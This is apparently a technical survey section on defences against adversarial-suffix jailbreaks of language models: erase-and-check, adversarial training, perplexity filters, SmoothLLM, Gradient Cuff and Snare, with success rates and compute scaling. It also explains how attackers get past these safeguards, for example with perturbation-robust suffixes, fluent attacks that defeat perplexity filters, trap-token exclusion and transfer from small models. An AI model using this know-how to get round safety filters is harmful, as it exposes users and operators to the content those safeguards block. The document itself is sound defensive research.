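*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence called erase-and-check, which places a safety filter in front of the model. The filter examines the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. If it flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

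If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is exactly the original request. So for any request $P$ and any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\Pr[\text{system rejects } P+s]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{filter flags } P].$$

With a limit of 20 tokens, the filter makes 21 checks, and the guarantee covers all 10^90 suffixes, however the attacker finds them. If the filter always flags a request, no suffix within the limit will work for that request.

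The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy. With Llama 2 as the filter, it covers 92% of 520 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, it covers all 120 test requests. A filter that catches all 120 could still miss about 2.5% of harmful requests, even among requests of the same kind. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request or adds more tokens than the limit allows.

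The filter has its own landscape, which is easy to search. GCG reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate from 100% to zero with 12 added tokens when the filter ran without the erasing step. Erasing tokens is therefore essential to the defence.

It also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each of 21 checks wrongly flagged 1% of safe prompts, and the errors were independent, the system would reject 19% of them. In tests on safe prompts written by ChatGPT, the Llama 2 version rejected only 3% and the DistilBERT version 2%. But *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) reports that erase-and-check rejected almost all of a set of questions from real chatbot users. That test used the protected chat models themselves as filters, so the difference could come from the filter, the questions or both.

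Covering tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt takes more checks. With DistilBERT, checking for a single inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but checking for six tokens scattered anywhere took 28 seconds. A faster variant for suffixes checks a random 30% of the shortened versions and caught more than 90% of GCG's attacks, though those attacks targeted the plain filter. The variant checks the original request only 30% of the time, so an attacker who found a suffix that still got past the filter when partly erased could succeed much more often.

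### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and training it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, each round used GCG to attack 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

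Each round of training removes some of the solutions the current search can find, and the next round searches for others, so the training protects best in the parts of the landscape that the attacks explored. Models trained on GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix one token at a time. Larger models resisted strings inserted near the end of the prompt fairly well, but the protection did not carry over reliably to strings placed before the prompt, whatever the model's size.

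Training against a weak search leaves in place the suffixes that a stronger search finds. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data for models trained on suffixes of random tokens. No model of any size got GCG's success rate down to 10%, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. Random suffixes mostly come from poor regions of the landscape, so they give the model little practice with the unusually effective suffixes that GCG finds.

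R2D2, the model that mostly withstood random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, was trained against suffixes that GCG kept updating. When they switched to a prompt containing worked examples and ran random search again, the attack succeeded on all 50 requests. The training had protected R2D2 against suffixes attached to plain requests, but the new prompt moved the search to a different landscape.

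Safety training can even make local search easier. *Risk Under Pressure* compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training by reinforcement learning. After ten GCG steps, the success rate was 36% on the original and 67% on the version with extra training. Against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, the extra training lowered the success rate from 98% to 75%. According to the paper, the results differ because the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's token strings. Ten steps is a very short search, so the GCG result describes the start of the descent more than the whole landscape.

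Another kind of training, circuit breaking, pushes a model's internal states away from their usual pattern when it produces harmful text, so the answer should break down even if the model has begun with an agreeable phrase. A search can still find suffixes at low points in the target-loss landscape, but fewer of them should make the model comply, and an attacker would need a score that reflects more of the answer than its opening.

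### Filtering out improbable text

Most suffixes that GCG finds look like nonsense, so a simple defence is to reject improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a suffix of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\!\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i\mid \text{earlier text})\right).$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones.

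A limit on perplexity also limits the number of suffixes that can pass. If the limit is $K$, every accepted suffix of 20 tokens has a probability of at least $K^{-20}$. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most $K^{20}$ suffixes pass. With a limit of 100, at most 10^40 suffixes pass, or about one in 10^50 of the original candidates. The filter may still leave far more suffixes than any search could try, and some of them may work.

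The filter also removes neighbours. If about 100 tokens are plausible at each position, a 20-token suffix has about 2,000 acceptable neighbours instead of 640,000, so a search should get stuck more often. Some attacks still succeed. In a small test by Howe and colleagues, BEAST got past a perplexity filter because it chooses from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability.

### Blurring the score

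SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and bases its reply on the model's answers to all the copies. A suffix then has to work in most of its altered forms, so its score becomes an average over nearby strings. This removes isolated solutions but leaves those in the middle of a large cluster of solutions.

Suppose each token in a 20-token suffix has an independent 10% chance of being altered in each copy, and the attack succeeds if the suffix works in at least six of ten copies. If any change breaks the suffix, it has a 12% chance of working in each copy, and the attack has only a 0.04% chance of succeeding. If each altered token has just a 30% chance of breaking the suffix, those chances rise to 54% and 49%. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore search for suffixes that survive changes, for example by scoring each candidate on several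 altered copies.

Random changes also damage ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues tested the defences on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 27.1% with SmoothLLM, barely better than guessing, and 41.1% with a perplexity filter. Vicuna-7B scored 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 48.7% with the filter.

### Detecting steep regions

Gradient Cuff, a defence by Hu and colleagues, leaves the landscape unchanged and uses its shape to detect attacks. The refusal loss of a prompt is the probability that the model does not refuse it. The defence samples ten answers and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, it adds small random shifts to the prompt's embeddings to estimate how steeply the refusal loss changes, and rejects the prompt if the slope is above a threshold.

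The idea is that a successful attack often sits near a boundary where small changes bring refusals back. A harmless question usually has no such boundary nearby, so its refusal loss is flat. Hu and colleagues observed this difference and set the threshold to refuse no more than 5% of ordinary validation queries.

| Model | Defence | Attacks refused | Harmless test queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
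| Llama-2-7B-Chat | First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | First step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |

These are averages over six kinds of attack. The slope test clearly adds protection, particularly on Vicuna, but it may partly measure sampling noise, because each point's refusal rate comes from only ten answers. If a model refused a prompt 30% of the time at every nearby point, the true slope would be zero, but two estimates would typically differ by about 0.2. Dividing that difference by 0.02, the size of the shift, gives a large slope. A prompt that the model never refuses produces no such noise. Gradient Cuff may therefore catch some attacks simply because the model refuses them inconsistently.

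Hu and colleagues also adapted three attacks to lower the measured slope. Adapting GCG barely helped, and Gradient Cuff still refused 98.6% of the adapted prompts on Llama-2 and 88.0% on Vicuna. But adapting PAIR cut the refusal rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%. The test can take up to 110 sampled answers per prompt, though a system can generate many of them at once.

### One comparison across five attacks

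*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, using 100 requests and five attacks. Probe is a version of GCG that screens candidates with a small model, and Transfer is designed to find suffixes that also work on other models. AutoDAN evolves readable text, and JSAA combines the hand-written prompt of Andriushchenko and colleagues with random search. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three models.

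| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Probe | 30 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Transfer | 69 | 38 | 17 | 7 |
| AutoDAN | 46 | 46 | 38 | 9 |
| JSAA | 85 | 85 | 51 | 31 |
| Average | 53 | 36 | 23 | 10 |

The perplexity filter stopped most GCG suffixes but had no effect on AutoDAN or JSAA. AutoDAN's text is fluent, and JSAA's long readable prompt probably keeps the average perplexity low even if the suffix is nonsense. Gradient Cuff's average doesn't show how much its effect varied between models. It stopped JSAA almost completely on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but on Qwen it only reduced JSAA's success rate from 94% to 92%.

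Separate guard models, which classify prompts or answers as safe or harmful, did better still. Two of them, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, kept average attack success at 1% or below, but added between 2 and 12 seconds per prompt and needed many gigabytes of memory. The comparison doesn't show how well they would withstand a search aimed at the guard itself, like the one that defeated the plain DistilBERT filter.

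### How Snare plants false minima

Du and colleagues' own defence, Snare, changes the landscape deliberately. They choose 100 trap tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text and fine-tune the model so that suffixes containing them attract a search but don't work. If the search finds a working suffix, they hope it will contain a trap token, which would make the attack easy to recognise.

During training, the program takes a random suffix $s$ and makes a second version $s'$ by putting a trap token at one random position. Let $L(s,a)$ be the target loss for the harmful opening $a$, let $b$ be a harmless reply that is not a refusal, and let $G_v$ be the gradient score of token $v$, where lower means more promising. Write $T$ for the set of trap tokens and $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. The four losses, averaged over requests and suffixes, are

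$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{opt}} &= \bigl(L(s',a)-L(s,a)+0.42\bigr)_+\\
\ell_{\text{grad}} &= \bigl(\min_{v\in T}G_v-\min_{v\notin T}G_v+0.19\bigr)_+\\
\ell_{\text{safe}} &= \bigl(2.0-L(s',a)\bigr)_+\\
\ell_{\text{sem}} &= \bigl(L(s',b)-L(s',a)+0.95\bigr)_+
\end{aligned}
$$

The first loss is zero only if adding the trap token lowers the target loss by at least 0.42. The second puts a trap token at the top of the gradient ranking. The third penalises a trap suffix whose target loss falls below 2.0. At that loss, the model would begin with the harmful phrase about 14% of the time. The fourth makes the harmless reply more likely than the harmful one, which is meant to fool attacks that stop as soon as the model no longer refuses. The fifth is an ordinary training loss that preserves the model's other abilities.

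If a random suffix has a target loss of 3.0, any loss between 2.0 and 2.58 for its trap version satisfies the first and third conditions. If the random suffix starts at 2.2, the two conditions conflict, because the trap version's loss would have to be both below 1.78 and above 2.0. The training therefore creates a shallow hollow among poor suffixes but does little to shape the region of unusually good ones, where a long search spends most of its time.

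### Where Snare's low success rate comes from

Du and colleagues report that the untraced success rate fell from 0.53 to 0.01, and that 87.9% of the remaining successes were traced. Each attack made 300 attempts, 100 on each of three models.

| Attack | Success without defence | Successes with Snare | Traced | Untraced success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 9 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Probe | 30% | 5 | 1 | 1.3% |
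| Transfer | 69% | 91 | 91 | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 46% | 4 | 3 | 0.3% |
| JSAA | 85% | 15 | 10 | 1.7% |
| All | 53% | 124 | 109 | 1.0% |

Counting both traced and untraced successes, the attack success rate under Snare is 8.3%, down from 53% but close to Gradient Cuff's 10%. Excluding traced successes lowers the rate to 1%, and 91 of the 109 traced successes came from a single attack. Snare traced 18 of the 33 successes from the other four attacks.

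Tracing amounts to a filter for rare tokens. It flags any prompt that contains even one trap token, and the 1% figure holds only if flagged attacks count as failures. With a stricter threshold, set at the 99th percentile of scores for ordinary text, it traced only 4% of successes, and the untraced rate was 8.1%. False alarms occurred on about 0.2% of harmless inputs for Qwen and Llama-3, but 5% for Vicuna.

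The traps may explain little of the fall in GCG's success. Only 20% of the final suffixes that GCG found on the defended Qwen contained a trap token. Untraced success stayed at zero when Du and colleagues removed both losses that make traps attractive, $\ell_{\text{opt}}$ and $\ell_{\text{grad}}$, and also when they removed the other two losses instead. Snare also lowered the success of hand-written prompts from 38% to 4%, although these involve no token search. The fine-tuning seems to make the models safer in ways that don't depend on leading a search into a trap.

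Ordinary refusal training on the same requests doesn't fully explain Snare's effect. Against AutoDAN, that training reduced success from 29% to 14% on Llama-3 and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna, and had no effect on Qwen. Snare reduced untraced success to 1% or less on all three. It impaired ordinary use only slightly on Llama-3 and Qwen, where MMLU scores fell by 0.7 and 1.5 points, but Vicuna's score fell by 4.2 points.

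The judge affects all of these figures. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. An answer with some prohibited content could score 4, so a defence that made harmful answers less complete would appear to have stopped them.

### Snare against attackers who know about it

Du and colleagues ran three adaptive tests, all with GCG on Qwen. In the first, the attacker excluded between 20% and 100% of the trap tokens from the search. With all of them excluded, only 1% of final suffixes triggered the trace, and none produced a successful attack. In the second, a penalty on trap tokens reduced their use, but no attack succeeded. In the third, the attacker knew every trap token and ran GCG for up to 4,000 steps, but still failed.

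These results support the claim that Snare's protection against GCG doesn't depend on tracing. But standard GCG already had no untraced successes on this model, so the tests started with the case where Snare was strongest. A more revealing test would exclude trap tokens from Transfer, which still succeeded in 30% of attempts. Excluding them restricts the attacker very little, since 100 tokens are a tiny share of the vocabulary. If all 91 Transfer successes still worked without the trap tokens, the untraced rate over the five attacks would rise from 1.0% to 7.1%.

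The longest search, at 4,000 steps, was also smaller than its step count suggests. Du and colleagues' standard GCG setting tests 64 candidates per step. If they kept that setting, the search tested 256,000 candidates, as many as one full run by Zou and colleagues. The average loss was still falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 1.07 after 2,000 and 0.95 after 4,000.

It is unclear what stopped these searches. If the loss is summed over tokens, as the paper defines it, a loss of 0.95 gives the target phrase a probability of 39%. Greedy decoding must also produce the phrase once this summed loss falls below 0.69, as it probably did in some runs. In those runs, the model would have begun by agreeing but continued harmlessly. If the program instead averaged the loss, as many do, the searches were still far from the target. Du and colleagues describe the defended landscape as rugged, but their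 evidence is a two-dimensional picture of a search path, which can't show how rugged the full landscape is.

### Why bent gradients have a poor record

Past failures are a reason to be cautious about any defence that works by misleading the search. In their paper on erase-and-check, Kumar and colleagues point out that new attacks have repeatedly broken defences for image classifiers. They cite "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. A defence can make gradients useless without removing the inputs that fool the model. Attackers can still look for those inputs by estimating the gradient another way, searching without gradients, or attacking a similar model that lacks the defence.

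Language models have followed the same pattern. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking 12 recent defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

The objection applies most directly to Snare's second loss, which changes only the gradient ranking. On an undefended Llama-2, random proposals worked almost as well as GCG's, so an attacker could ignore the ranking, propose tokens at random and compare their exact losses. Snare's other losses change the scores, so random proposals wouldn't avoid their effect.

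Two of the five attacks in the main experiment, AutoDAN and JSAA, don't use gradients. Snare reduced the success of both, which is evidence that it does more than hide gradients. But according to the listed settings, JSAA ran only five optimisation iterations per attempt, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000, so most of JSAA's success without a defence probably came from its hand-written prompt. A long random search that excludes trap tokens would be a much stronger test.

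### What attack and defence cost as models grow

A defence that leaves working suffixes in place can still be useful if finding them takes a lot of computation. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has used a given amount on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the relation was roughly a straight line for each model, with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would increase the amount the attacker needs by a factor of only 10.

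At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker gained an advantage when both sides doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, because attacking larger models took more compute for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. The evidence for the trend comes from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The comparison also doesn't account for the fact that the defender trains the model once, while an attacker without a universal suffix needs compute for each new search.

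In an October 2026 reanalysis, Canale estimated how much computation defenders needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% on a spam-detection task, for eight models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computation grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so doubling the model's size raised it by about half. As a share of the computation used to train the original model, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponents for three other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

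These exponents may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for the small models. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but the exponent estimated from them is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the other exponents are too low. The analysis also fixes the attack at 128 GCG steps, so it doesn't measure how much compute the defence would need if attackers' budgets grew too.

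*Risk Under Pressure* compares how much computation an attacker needs against Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Reaching a 50% success rate with GCG took 20 times as much computation on the larger model, mostly because that model is about 15 times as large. The search itself needed only slightly more steps. By the paper's formula for computation, GCG reached 50% on the larger model after about two steps. Either many of the requests were close to working before the search began or the judge was lenient, so the result is weak evidence about requests that need a long search.

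The effort needed for other attacks grew much more slowly. With ready-made prompt templates, the effort needed to reach 50% success rose by a factor of only 2.8, and ten attempts still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model. GCG succeeded on 73% after ten steps. Making local search harder therefore offers little protection if an easier attack works as well.

An attacker can also run the search on a small model and try the resulting suffixes on a large one. Suffixes found on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. That rate rose quickly over the first few search steps and then levelled off.
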